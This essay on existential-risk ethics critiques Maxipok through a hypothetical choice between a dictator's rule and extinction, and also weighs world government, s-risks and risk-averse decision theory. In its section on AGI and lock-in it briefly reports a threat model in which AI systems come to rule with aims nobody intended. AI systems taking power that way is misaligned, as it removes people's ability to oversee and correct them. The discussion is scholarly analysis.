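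The division is partly a convention. One could instead multiply the change in probability by the new value K₁, and the change in value by the old probability P₀. The government's impacts would then be +0.0095 and −0.0495, which also add to −0.04.

The formula has no term for what happens in a catastrophe, so it treats every catastrophe as worth zero. An act that replaced a 20% risk of extinction with a 20% risk of the dictatorship in our example would have no existential impact and no trajectory impact. If d is 0.01, the act's true value is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002. This omission is small when comparing good futures, but it means the formula, like Maxipok, cannot rank a slightly better dystopia above extinction.

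MacAskill and Assadi use the two impacts to state a precise version of Maxipok. On this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any act that is near-best in overall impact must also be close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an act with at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Important decisions in which the best act does most of its good in another way would refute this version. Suppose a campaign against extinction would gain 0.01, all of it existential impact, while reforming a future world government's constitution would gain 0.02 in trajectory impact and only 0.001 in existential impact. The reform is better overall, although it has a tenth of the campaign's existential impact.

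### Are likely futures either near-worthless or near-best?

Maxipok would be much safer if people could hardly affect how good a surviving civilisation turned out to be. This roughly follows from a claim that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. It says that a graph of how likely the future is to have each possible value has one peak near zero and another at some very high value, with little in between, and that no act can move the future outside those two peaks. Bostrom accepted a similar condition in a passage they quote, where he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

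The upper peak would have to be very narrow. A world worth 0.95 is very good by any ordinary standard, but the missing 0.05 outweighs a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk. If people can reduce the risk by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, then a certain loss of more than one ten-thousandth of the future's value outweighs that reduction. Supporters of Maxipok therefore need to show that successful futures are almost equally good and that people can change the probability of catastrophe by much more than the remaining differences in value.

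One reason to believe in Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge towards the best path over time. If so, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who holds all power. He might learn what is good and not care. If he feared that moral knowledge would change his aims, he might make sure he never acquired it.

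A more sophisticated argument for convergence is that as people get richer, they quickly run out of ways to benefit themselves but can keep spending on moral aims. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. An extra unit adds 1/x if she spends it on herself and 0.001 if she spends it on doing good, so she spends everything beyond her first 1,000 units on doing good. If she has a million units, that is 99.9% of her wealth, even though her concern for doing good is weak. In a rich enough future, even a fairly selfish dictator might behave this way.

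But some selfish desires have no limit. A person may want to live as long as possible or own as many galaxies as possible. Many people may each want to be the richest, and no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. Others may spend nearly everything on a mistaken morality, such as building endless temples to their god. In a free society, people who sincerely want to do whatever is right may share their evidence and come to agree, though they could agree on something false. A dictator who has silenced everyone else has no one to learn from.

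Another defence of Dichotomy is that there may be an upper limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living among restored nature, with hardly any suffering. They find it intuitive that people should not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of extinction, however good the better future would be. A theory with an upper limit can explain this intuition, because the common-sense utopia may already be close to the limit.

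The limit has to be in a fairly narrow range. If it were too high, surviving civilisations could still differ greatly in value. If it were so low that the world had already nearly reached it, extinction would mean losing little value. A low limit can also make the dictatorship almost as valuable as the good future. Suppose the regime has 10^14 units of welfare, the good future has 10^16, and the value of a total W is 1 − e^(−W/B), where a smaller B means that value levels off sooner. If B is 10^18, d is still about 0.01. At 10^15 it is about 0.095, and at 10^13 it is more than 0.999. With a limit that low, the dictatorship belongs in the upper peak, and a utilitarian should accept it unless the engineers are almost certain to succeed.

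Limits on value have other problems. They make today's best choice depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens fared, since that determines how close the universe already is to the limit. If the universe already contains a great deal of value, humans can make only a small difference to the total. The curve is nearly straight over small differences, so someone who accepts a limit would then act much like someone who does not.

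It is also hard to believe that badness has a limit. Imagine a solar system full of beings in agony, and a device that will either make this hell ten times as large or end it painlessly. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, using the device is justified only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. But suppose badness has no limit and goodness has a low one. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, and MacAskill and Assadi calculate that even a one-in-10^22 chance of somebody filling them all with suffering would give human survival a negative expected value, so a theory meant to support Maxipok would imply that extinction is better.

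The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. If only pleasure matters, for instance, the best use is whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that used its resources differently, however pleasant it was, might achieve less than a thousandth of the possible value. On this view, a free humanity that never found the best use would be worth almost as little as our dictatorship.

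The evidence for such large differences is mixed. Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. In a thought experiment suggested by MacAskill and Assadi, most people would probably prefer ten years as good as their best moments to three days of the best possible experience followed by ten years of neutral life. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so this preference suggests that the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as the best that people have now. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and humans did not evolve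 to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

They also give a reason to doubt Dichotomy even if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. Different groups may divide up the resources of space and keep their shares, because a star system is probably easier to defend than to attack. If the groups that put resources to the best use control 30% of them and everyone else achieves almost nothing, the future is worth about 0.3. Depending on the shares, its value could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and people could raise it by changing the shares slightly before the division.

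With a great many groups, however, their differences might average out. Suppose 10,000 groups have equal shares, and each independently has an even chance of finding the best use. The future would then almost always be worth between 0.49 and 0.51, and humanity's survival until the division would matter far more than any one group's luck. This restores something like Dichotomy, but only if the groups' chances are independent and nobody can change them all at once. If early decisions could raise every group's chance from 50% to 55%, the expected value of the future would rise by a tenth.

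The other general argument concerns uncertainty. Someone who gives equal credence to Dichotomy and to a view on which futures vary smoothly in value should average their predictions, which leaves plenty of probability on futures of middling value. A supporter of Maxipok can reply that Dichotomy's predictions should count for more if the best futures would be a thousand times better given Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning gives even more weight to theories on which the best futures are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. They say it therefore leads to a form of fanaticism, in which the most extreme theory prevails however unlikely it is.

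Finally, someone might defend Maxipok on the grounds that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. A world government's 5% loss would then fade. But dictatorships would fade as well, and only the end of civilisation would be irreversible. This supports a different rule, maximising the probability that civilisation survives. By that rule, people should accept the dictator's offer whenever his rockets are more likely to work than the engineers'. MacAskill and Assadi reject the premise because they think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

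### Is this fair to Maxipok?

Defenders of Maxipok can object that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, so some bad advice doesn't refute it. The precise version makes a much stronger claim, and one kind of important decision in which the best act does little to reduce existential risk is enough to refute it. Showing that such acts exist does not tell anyone how to find them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest looking for "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, but they don't show that this rule would work better in practice than Maxipok. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree on avoiding the end of the world than on which values should shape the future.

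This seems right as a defence of the rule's everyday use. A foundation deciding between asteroid detection and pandemic vaccines can reasonably follow Maxipok, because neither is likely to make a surviving civilisation much worse. But Maxipok is a poor guide to the choices in this report, where people reduce extinction risk by accepting a worse form of survival.

Defenders can also argue that Strong World Government is unrepresentative because its effect is so mild. Perhaps most harmful lock-ins would leave humanity with less than a tenth of what it could have had. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, which people following Maxipok would already try to avoid. Suppose that the world government has a 5% chance of becoming a worthless permanent tyranny and otherwise does no harm. Its expected value is 0.95, the same as in the original case, where the 5% loss was certain and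 had no weight under Maxipok. A 5% chance of losing everything has full weight under the rule. The chance of an OK outcome is now 95% with the government and 99% without it, so Maxipok and expected value both favor rejecting the government.

How much this reply helps depends on what a world government would probably be like. Maxipok was designed for dangers like a small chance of tyranny, but a bland bureaucracy that makes everything slightly worse forever is a counterexample to it.

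### Surveillance, world government and Caplan's warning

Bostrom later considered a similar choice in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not keep such a discovery secret for long, and even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be too many attacks for civilisation to survive.

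Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

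Bostrom guesses that changing people's motives enough to halve the number willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5% or 10%, since a sufficiently powerful weapon needs only one willing user. He argues that general protection would require extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the recordings. The system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

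The devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis can be any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. He sets the threshold there because people who distrust surveillance might still accept it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. But for a totalist, this threshold is far too low to justify a risk of permanent tyranny. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion, or about one part in eight million of the 10^16 lives that a billion years on Earth could contain. If civilisation would fully recover, a totalist should not accept even a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent, worthless tyranny to prevent one such event. The argument for surveillance is much stronger in a version of the hypothesis that Bostrom mentions but does not focus on, in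 which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe.

By contrast, *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, treats world government as a possible route to totalitarianism. In the passage that Econlib reproduces, Caplan argues from the history of totalitarianism for moderation and inaction. An earlier preview on Econlib (2005) raised the question of whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident.

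The two concerns fit into one calculation. Suppose a world government moves x of probability from extinction to the good future, and t from the good future to a lasting dystopia. Its effect on expected value is

x − (1 − d)·t

If d is 0.01, the government is worth having only if it removes at least 0.99 points of extinction risk for each point of totalitarian risk it adds. This is much lower than the 99 points required when the people saved from extinction end up under the dictator, because here they go on to the good future. The exact value of d also matters little here, as long as it is close to zero. Somebody who thinks a permanent tyranny is slightly better than extinction and somebody who thinks it slightly worse would give nearly the same advice if they agreed about x and t.

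According to *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of one world government, a single government would reduce most of the large existential risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, but a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* gives reasons to expect t to be large. People harmed by a national government can sometimes move abroad, but nobody could leave a world government. Voters already know little about national politics and would find a world government even harder to supervise.

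Some critics think Bostrom neglects this danger. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* calls his plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter replied that he discusses the downsides of both surveillance and global governance. Bostrom does acknowledge them, warning that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he says almost nothing about how likely this is, because he thinks the dangers are already well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

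He does answer the suggestion that people should wait until they see a black ball before they give up any freedom. Building a reliable surveillance system would take years, while the warning might come only days or hours before the attack. For example, a blogger might explain how to turn last week's biology paper into a weapon. A clear danger also doesn't guarantee cooperation. The superpowers kept most of their nuclear weapons for decades, although both sides accepted that the threat was real.

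One compromise is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it. Designers could require several independent groups to approve each use. He adds that building the system carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a more reckless project unnecessary during a crisis, and that some added risk might be worth accepting anyway. By the calculation above, a standby system that raised the chance of permanent tyranny by half a percentage point would have to reduce extinction risk by about the same amount to be worth building.

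## Can a bad lasting future improve, or turn out worse than extinction?

The calculations so far gave the dictatorship a single value, d, for as long as it lasts. But a regime might fall, or it might become far crueller. Suppose that its subjects eventually escape into the good future with probability q, that it turns into a hell worth −h with probability s, and that otherwise it stays as it is. Its expected value is then

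V = (1 − q − s)·d + q − s·h

The table shows what this does to a regime with a d of 0.01.

| Chance of escape (q) | Chance of hell (s) | Badness of the hell (h) | Value of the regime (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0 | – | 0.109 |
| 10% | 2% | 1 | 0.089 |
| 10% | 2% | 10 | −0.091 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.009 |

A 10% chance of escape makes the dictator's offer almost eleven times as valuable. Holding out is then the better gamble only if the engineers who might build rival rockets have about an 11% chance of success, instead of 1%. If there is also a 2% chance of a hell ten times as bad as the good future is good, extinction is better than the dictatorship. In the last row, the hell is a hundred times as bad as the good future is good, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of it lowers the offer's expected value by slightly more than the chance of escape raised it.

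The original d contributes less than 0.01 to every row after the first. If d were −0.01, the regime in the second row would still be worth 0.091. So someone who thinks the subjects' lives are slightly worse than nothing could still prefer the dictatorship to extinction, because of what might come afterwards.

The formula ignores how long an escape takes. In a future of a million years, a regime that falls after a century takes up only 0.01% of the time, while one that falls after half a million years takes up half. Small yearly chances of escape also add up. A regime with a 0.1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than one chance in twenty thousand of lasting ten thousand. For q to be as low as 10% over a million years, the yearly chance of escape has to average about one in ten million, so calling a dictatorship permanent is a very strong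 claim.

The same arithmetic applies to hell. If escape and hell are both permanent, and each has a constant chance of happening every year, one of them will almost certainly happen eventually. Ignoring the small value the regime has until then, the regime is better than extinction only if escape is more than h times as likely as hell each year.

### Leaving the decision to later generations

One reason to accept almost any future that people survive is that they can reconsider it later, unlike extinction. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims should see great option value in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that a surviving humanity could always let itself go extinct later, or reduce its population. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's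 thesis in philosophy, quotes both passages and criticises the argument.

Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. Its expected value is zero, the same as extinction. If later generations will find out which future they are in, and will end a bad one before it does much harm, the −1 becomes 0. Survival is then worth 0.5, all of it option value. If they would end only one bad future in ten, survival is worth 0.5 − 0.45, or 0.05.

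According to the thesis, the option to change course is worth little unless later generations are able and willing to use it. But people who are wise, powerful and coordinated enough to end a bad future for moral reasons would seldom be living in one, because the bad futures that worry people mostly come from power without wisdom or coordination.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same criticism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, although they favour reducing extinction risk. They consider the choice of whether to settle space. To refrain for moral reasons, later generations would have to judge the matter better than people can today, resist strong economic incentives, and coordinate well enough to stop any single group from settling space on its own. But most of the expected harm lies in futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse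 than we would. In one of their models, the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and the option to refrain adds only 0.07.

Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, calls the argument circular. The main worry about survival is that humanity will use its options badly, so a defender can't answer it by assuming that humanity will use them well. A bad future would also be hard to shut down, particularly once self-copying probes have left for other stars. Anthis gives the argument more weight if extinction threatens very soon, because the people who avert it would then still have some control over what came next. The argument is also stronger if the main dangers are aliens or evolution rather than human choices.

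Ord's three kinds of dystopia show how the option can fail. In an undesired dystopia, such as the world of compulsory electric shocks, everybody wants to stop, but nobody can safely go first. In a desired dystopia, people could stop but see no reason to. Under a dictator, some people want to end the regime, but only the dictator could, and he does not want to.

Option value is therefore a weak argument for the dictator's offer, which gives up nearly as many choices as extinction does. It is a better argument for postponing anything irreversible. The thesis allows for unusual cases in which a small, determined group might end a terrible future, though a group with that power could also end a wonderful one.

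### Could a dictatorship be permanent?

A ruler who would never give up power may still lose it. Every past regime has ended or changed, usually for reasons beyond its rulers' control. Rulers died, and their successors wanted different things. Subjects rebelled, foreign powers intervened, and new technologies upset old arrangements.

In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist adds a biological reason to expect change. Over thousands of generations, any inherited trait that helped people resist the regime or do well under it would spread, so the population it governed would keep changing. The ruling family would change too. A dictator may want his descendants to rule forever, but chance inheritance and bad marriages usually spoil such plans within a few generations.

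A commenter replied that technology could easily outpace evolution. A government might breed docile subjects, read their minds, or sterilise everyone and decide which children are born. Multicellular animals have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although cancer remains a threat. The commenter thought societies might get better at policing in the same way. The psychologist asked why rulers would bother. A ruler who wanted work done could automate it and would then have no use for subjects, in which case the danger would be extinction rather than endless oppression.

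That is a fair question about a ruler who wants labour, but a ruler might also want worshippers, or just want to stay in power. Evolution is also too slow to help most of the people concerned. A hundred generations take about 2,500 years, longer than any government has lasted.

The most detailed case for permanence depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued fixed aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years, but does not predict that anyone will build one.

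Such an institution would first have to keep an accurate record of its aims. People have always had to pass on their values by teaching and writing, and each generation misunderstands or alters some of them. But computers can store an entire artificial mind, with copies in many places, and correct copying errors almost perfectly. In a new situation, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask what it would decide.

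The institution would also need servants who stayed loyal. Human officials have their own ambitions, but designers could in principle build AI systems with no goals except the institution's. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people keep building more capable systems without learning how, the likely result is rule by AI systems with aims nobody intended. If designers do learn how, the institution could reset its systems regularly, have them check one another, and have several vote on hard cases. If eleven systems voted and each had an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong only about three times in ten thousand. Voting would not correct an error they all shared, so a cautious institution might forbid any line of thought that could change its values, even if that meant ending philosophy.

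Finally, the institution would have to survive attacks and disasters. If it already dominated the world, it could watch everybody closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for another planet. Volcanoes and asteroids mainly threaten civilisation by darkening the sky for a few years, and a prepared institution could use energy sources that don't depend on sunlight. The remaining threats are alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy and some upheaval in the universe.

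The evolutionary psychologist expected an AI ruler to face a dilemma. If its aims never changed, its subjects would eventually find its weaknesses. If it adapted to them, its aims would drift and the regime would not be permanent. The proposal to consult the original mind is a plausible answer, because it lets the institution change its methods but keep its aims. But nobody has tested such a system for even a decade, and an institution with fixed aims could still face a problem its designers had not imagined.

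Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, describes how a human ruler might remove the older causes of change. If Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also design their subjects to support them, and MacAskill thinks that people under a future dictatorship would probably support it for this reason. A ruler who knows that nobody will rebel doesn't need informers or prison camps.

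Subjects like these would lower q, since none of them would try to escape, but they might raise d. A population without fear or secret police could be much happier than the one in our example, though its future still wouldn't be good. By giving up the methods that make dictatorships miserable, the ruler would also have removed the main pressure to end his rule.

A regime can also become permanent over time. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who is secure for only ten years. He uses them to find ways to hold power for another twenty, during which he obtains AGI and entrenches himself permanently. History is therefore an uncertain guide to whether a regime will last. A regime with a constant yearly chance of falling will eventually fall, however small that chance is. But if the chance starts at 2% a year and halves every decade, the regime has roughly a two-thirds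 chance of never falling.

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. Whether this matters depends on how long the future would otherwise be. A billion years is a small part of the total if life in space could last for trillions of years, but nearly all of it if humanity's prospects end with the Earth. Aliens who defeated that power would also not necessarily free its subjects.

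Present-day dictators can't stop themselves from ageing or make their officials reliably loyal, so a high q seems reasonable for a regime built with present technology. It is much less reasonable if the ruler controls AI systems that do what he wants. People deciding whether to accept a dictator would need to know whether he had such systems, and a dictator who started without them might get them later.

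### Futures worse than extinction

In a 1931 passage that Anthis quotes, Winston Churchill imagined despotisms so powerful and wicked that "a fortunate collision with some wandering star" might be a merciful deliverance. In our example, that would mean hoping the asteroid hits.

Philosophers and researchers now call such futures s-risks, or suffering risks. Anthis quotes David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who define them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Such an event need not be worse than extinction. If humanity settled a billion happy planets and a thousand miserable ones, the suffering would be enormous, but a totalist would still prefer that future to an empty universe. A negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, would prefer the empty universe.

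The suffering could come from indifference rather than cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that people developed factory farming to get meat, not to make animals suffer. A future civilisation might similarly create conscious digital minds to do its work and ignore how they felt. These minds could far outnumber the people they worked for, in which case their welfare would largely determine whether the civilisation was better than nothing.

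Deliberate harm is probably rarer, but it could be much worse per unit of resources. Someone might create minds in agony out of sadism, for revenge, or to carry out a threat. Anyone who can create and torture other beings can threaten a ruler who cares about them. Anthis notes that threats often work without being carried out, and that people might deter them by committing in advance to ignore them.

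Things can also go wrong through a near miss, in which an attempt to create a good future mostly succeeds but fails in one respect that causes immense suffering. Suppose the founders of a regime value life above everything else and find a way to keep everyone alive indefinitely, but forget to provide for people in incurable pain. If their project had failed completely, it might have left nobody to suffer.

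Near misses make it risky to try to improve a dystopia. Suppose reformers have a 10% chance of turning the dictatorship into the good future and a 1% chance of causing a near miss with an h of 10. If d is 0.01, success adds 0.99 and a near miss subtracts 10.01, so the expected gain is 0.099 and the expected loss is 0.1001. Even though success is ten times as likely as a near miss, the attempt is slightly worse in expectation than leaving the regime alone.

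### The infernotopia gamble

The size of h depends partly on whether an outcome keeps getting worse as the number of victims grows. One test is MacAskill and Assadi's solar system full of agony, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Common-sense Infernotopia. A hypothetical device will either prevent this future painlessly or multiply its population by ten. If ten times as many victims make it ten times as bad, the device is worth using only when the chance of painless prevention is above 90%.

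Suppose instead that badness has a lower limit and the original hell is already close to it. Multiplying its population by ten might then make it only 1.1 times as bad, and using the device would be justified if its chance of success were above about 9%. That would mean accepting a 91% chance of condemning ten times as many beings to agony for a 9% chance of sparing them all. Few people would agree to that, which is why MacAskill and Assadi find a lower limit very implausible.

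They find an upper limit on goodness more intuitive. But if badness has no limit, a tiny chance that somebody fills the 10^22 or so star systems within reach with suffering makes human survival worse than extinction in expectation. A much smaller disaster could have the same effect. Suppose the best possible future is worth about 1 and a solar system full of agony about −1. A hell filling a thousand star systems would then have an h of 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of it would outweigh a guaranteed utopia in every other case.

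The same theory can rank the dictatorship first, extinction second and freedom last. Suppose the dictator never lets anyone leave the solar system, so that the worst he can do is worth about −1. With a d of 0.01, no chance of escape and a 0.5% chance of hell, his regime has an expected value of about 0.005. A free civilisation can spread, and if there is even a 1 in 10^20 chance that somebody will fill the reachable universe with suffering, its expected value is about −99.

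MacAskill and Assadi do not recommend extinction, and treat the threat to survival as a problem for theories that limit goodness. One response is to put no limit on goodness either, so that filling 10^22 star systems with happiness would be as good as filling them with suffering would be bad. Then h depends on how much suffering and how much happiness the same resources can produce. Anthis mentions 1 to 1 and 100 to 1 as possible views of this ratio. At 100 to 1, survival would be worthwhile only if the worst future were less than a hundredth as likely as the best. That condition is demanding, but far less demanding than one in 10^22.

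### Is human survival good on average?

People who work to prevent extinction usually assume the future will contain more good than bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend that assumption on a broadly totalist view. They argue that nearly everything at stake lies in futures where humanity settles space, because those contain most of the people and animals who will ever live.

They first consider a future in which life as it is now spreads into space, and reach no clear answer on whether it would be good. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in conditions that make their lives worse than not living, and many small wild animals die painfully soon after they are born. In the model, this future is good if an animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number.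 With the square root, an animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a hundredth of a person instead of a ten-thousandth, so the suffering of wild animals outweighs the happiness of people.

In their main argument, Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future agents will want with what we would want after long and careful reflection. The two could be parallel, so that future agents care about the same things; orthogonal, as when a ruler wants only to cover the galaxy in monuments; or anti-parallel, so that future agents seek exactly what we would most want to avoid. Very few of the countless possible aims are the precise opposite of ours, and people who reflect may also come to agree with us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future agents to put much more of their resources into creating what is good than into creating what is bad.

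This seems right about deliberate cruelty, but less reassuring about indifference. The ruler who wants monuments might build them with the labour of suffering minds, and factory farming shows how much harm people can do in pursuit of something else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, but think that even a little concern for such minds could greatly reduce their suffering. They conclude that the expected value of settling space is positive on most totalist views, and negative on views that give suffering considerably more weight than happiness.

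As an exercise in arguing the critical side, a group of writers on the EA Forum set out reasons why reducing extinction risk could have negative expected value. One of them concluded that survival was probably good, because people are more likely to set out to create value on a vast scale than to create misery. Others dispute the weight that totalists give to happiness. A totalist must accept that a world with any number of people in agony is better than a paradise if it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Someone who finds this unacceptable may think that a few miserable planets would spoil an otherwise wonderful galaxy.

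Anthis lists considerations on both sides before estimating a total. Those for survival include declining violence and poverty and the benefits of cooperation. Those against include humanity's record of harming animals and the possibility that suffering is simpler than anything very good, and so easier to produce. Such evidence is hard to count because the same fact can support either side. Anthis lists factory farming both as a harm that nobody intended, which suggests that people mean well, and as one that people could end but choose not to, which suggests the opposite.

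When Anthis combined scores for these considerations in different ways, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how the total varied with the method and the scorer, and are not probabilities of good and bad futures. Anthis advises readers to treat them with great caution, but concludes that improving the future deserves priority over ensuring there is one. Kruus is more sceptical, arguing in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we appear to know little or nothing about whether the long-term future is good on balance.

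The critics' doubts do not justify causing extinction. A failed attempt could leave the world damaged and more violent, with a worse future than it has now. Most people also want humanity to survive, and those who want to reduce suffering will need their cooperation.

### What would replace humanity?

All these estimates set the value of a world without humans at zero. But if *Homo sapiens* died out and other animals survived, another species might build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. MacAskill puts the chance of this above 50%. If it did not happen, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space. If both chances are exactly 50%, the chance that another civilisation replaces ours is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If the replacement would be as good as ours, the loss from human extinction is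 only a quarter as large as these estimates imply.

On these assumptions, a world without humans is worth about 0.75 of the good future, though somewhat less if the replacements arrive very late. A dictatorship that permanently kept every other civilisation out of its part of space would be worth 0.01 of it, so a totalist should prefer human extinction by a wide margin, even though every life under the dictator is worth living. The argument fails if the asteroid destroys all complex life and there are no aliens, or if the regime ends soon enough for others to take its place.

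Brauner and Grosse-Holz use replacement to make a different point, aimed at pessimists. They expect other civilisations to share fewer of our values than our own descendants would. Someone who thinks human settlement of space would be bad should therefore expect settlement by others to be worse, and may prefer that humanity survive to prevent it. But if the chance of replacement is 75%, the replacements have to be at least a third worse than humanity to make up for the 25% chance that space stays empty. If the chance is 10%, they have to be at least ten times as bad. Replacements that started millions of years later would also reach fewer stars, and so could do less harm.

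Even if human survival is good on average, survival under a particular dictator may not be. Suppose humanity, if it survives, has a 90% chance of the good future and a 10% chance of a tyranny worth −2. Survival is then worth 0.7, so preventing extinction is very good. But a rescue that can lead only to the tyranny is worth −2. Anyone considering the dictator's offer knows who will be in charge, and should estimate q, s and h for him instead of for humanity in general. With d at 0.01, a 10% chance of escape and an h of 10, the offer becomes worse than extinction once the chance of hell exceeds about 1.1%. The chance might be lower than that under a ruler who wants only to be obeyed, but probably not under one who enjoys punishing people.

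## Do risk aversion, tiny probabilities or ignorance change the answer?

Suppose refusing the dictator gives a 0.55 probability of the good future and a 0.45 probability of a hell as bad as the good future is good. Refusing then has an expected value of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, ten times the 0.01 his regime is sure to provide, so someone who maximises expected value should refuse. Many sensible people would accept the regime, and some decision theorists think they could do so rationally while agreeing with these numbers.

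### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that rational choice has three components: how much a person values each outcome, how likely she thinks it is, and her attitude to risk. Expected-value reasoning leaves out the last of these. Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. It multiplies each improvement by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes,

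risk-weighted value = worse + r(p) × (better − worse)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which makes an even chance of an improvement count for only a quarter of it. For her, refusing the dictator is worth

−1 + 0.55² × 2 = −0.395

An outcome that is certain keeps its ordinary value, so the regime is still worth 0.01 and extinction 0. Refusing now ranks last instead of first. She would need about a 71% chance of the good future to refuse, whereas an expected-value maximiser needs just over 50.5%.

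Someone who squares probabilities cares three times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. This caution is not extreme. Mogensen reports that Buchak thinks caring five times as much is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

Risk aversion also strengthens the case for settling rather than relying on engineers with a 2% chance of stopping the asteroid. If failure means extinction, holding out has a risk-weighted value of p², so the break-even probability is the square root of d. If the regime is worth only a hundredth of the good future (d = 0.01), the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. People who value the regime that low can now still accept it, because the engineers' 2% chance is below the new threshold.

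But a cautious person likes the regime only while it is safe. With the 10% chance of escape and the 2% chance of a hell worth −1 considered earlier, it had an expected value of 0.089. Its risk-weighted value is

−1 + 0.98² × 1.01 + 0.10² × 0.99 ≈ −0.020

so the cautious chooser would rather have extinction. Real dictatorships are seldom free of the risk of getting worse, and risk aversion may therefore count against the dictator as easily as for him.

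One objection to the theory is that it can lead someone to make a pair of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another pair she could have made. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), an earlier version of the argument discussed below, gives the example of a birdwatcher who can see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The next day she has a similar choice, except that the gamble pays off in exactly the conditions in which the first one fails. If she plays safe twice she sees 98 species, while the two gambles together guarantee 100. Pettigrew replies that a birdwatcher who knows about both choices in advance will take both gambles, and that one who does not know can hardly be blamed for missing the combination. The reply seems adequate here, because nobody deciding whether to hand over the world expects a second such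 choice that would offset the risk of the first.

### Would a cautious utilitarian hasten extinction?

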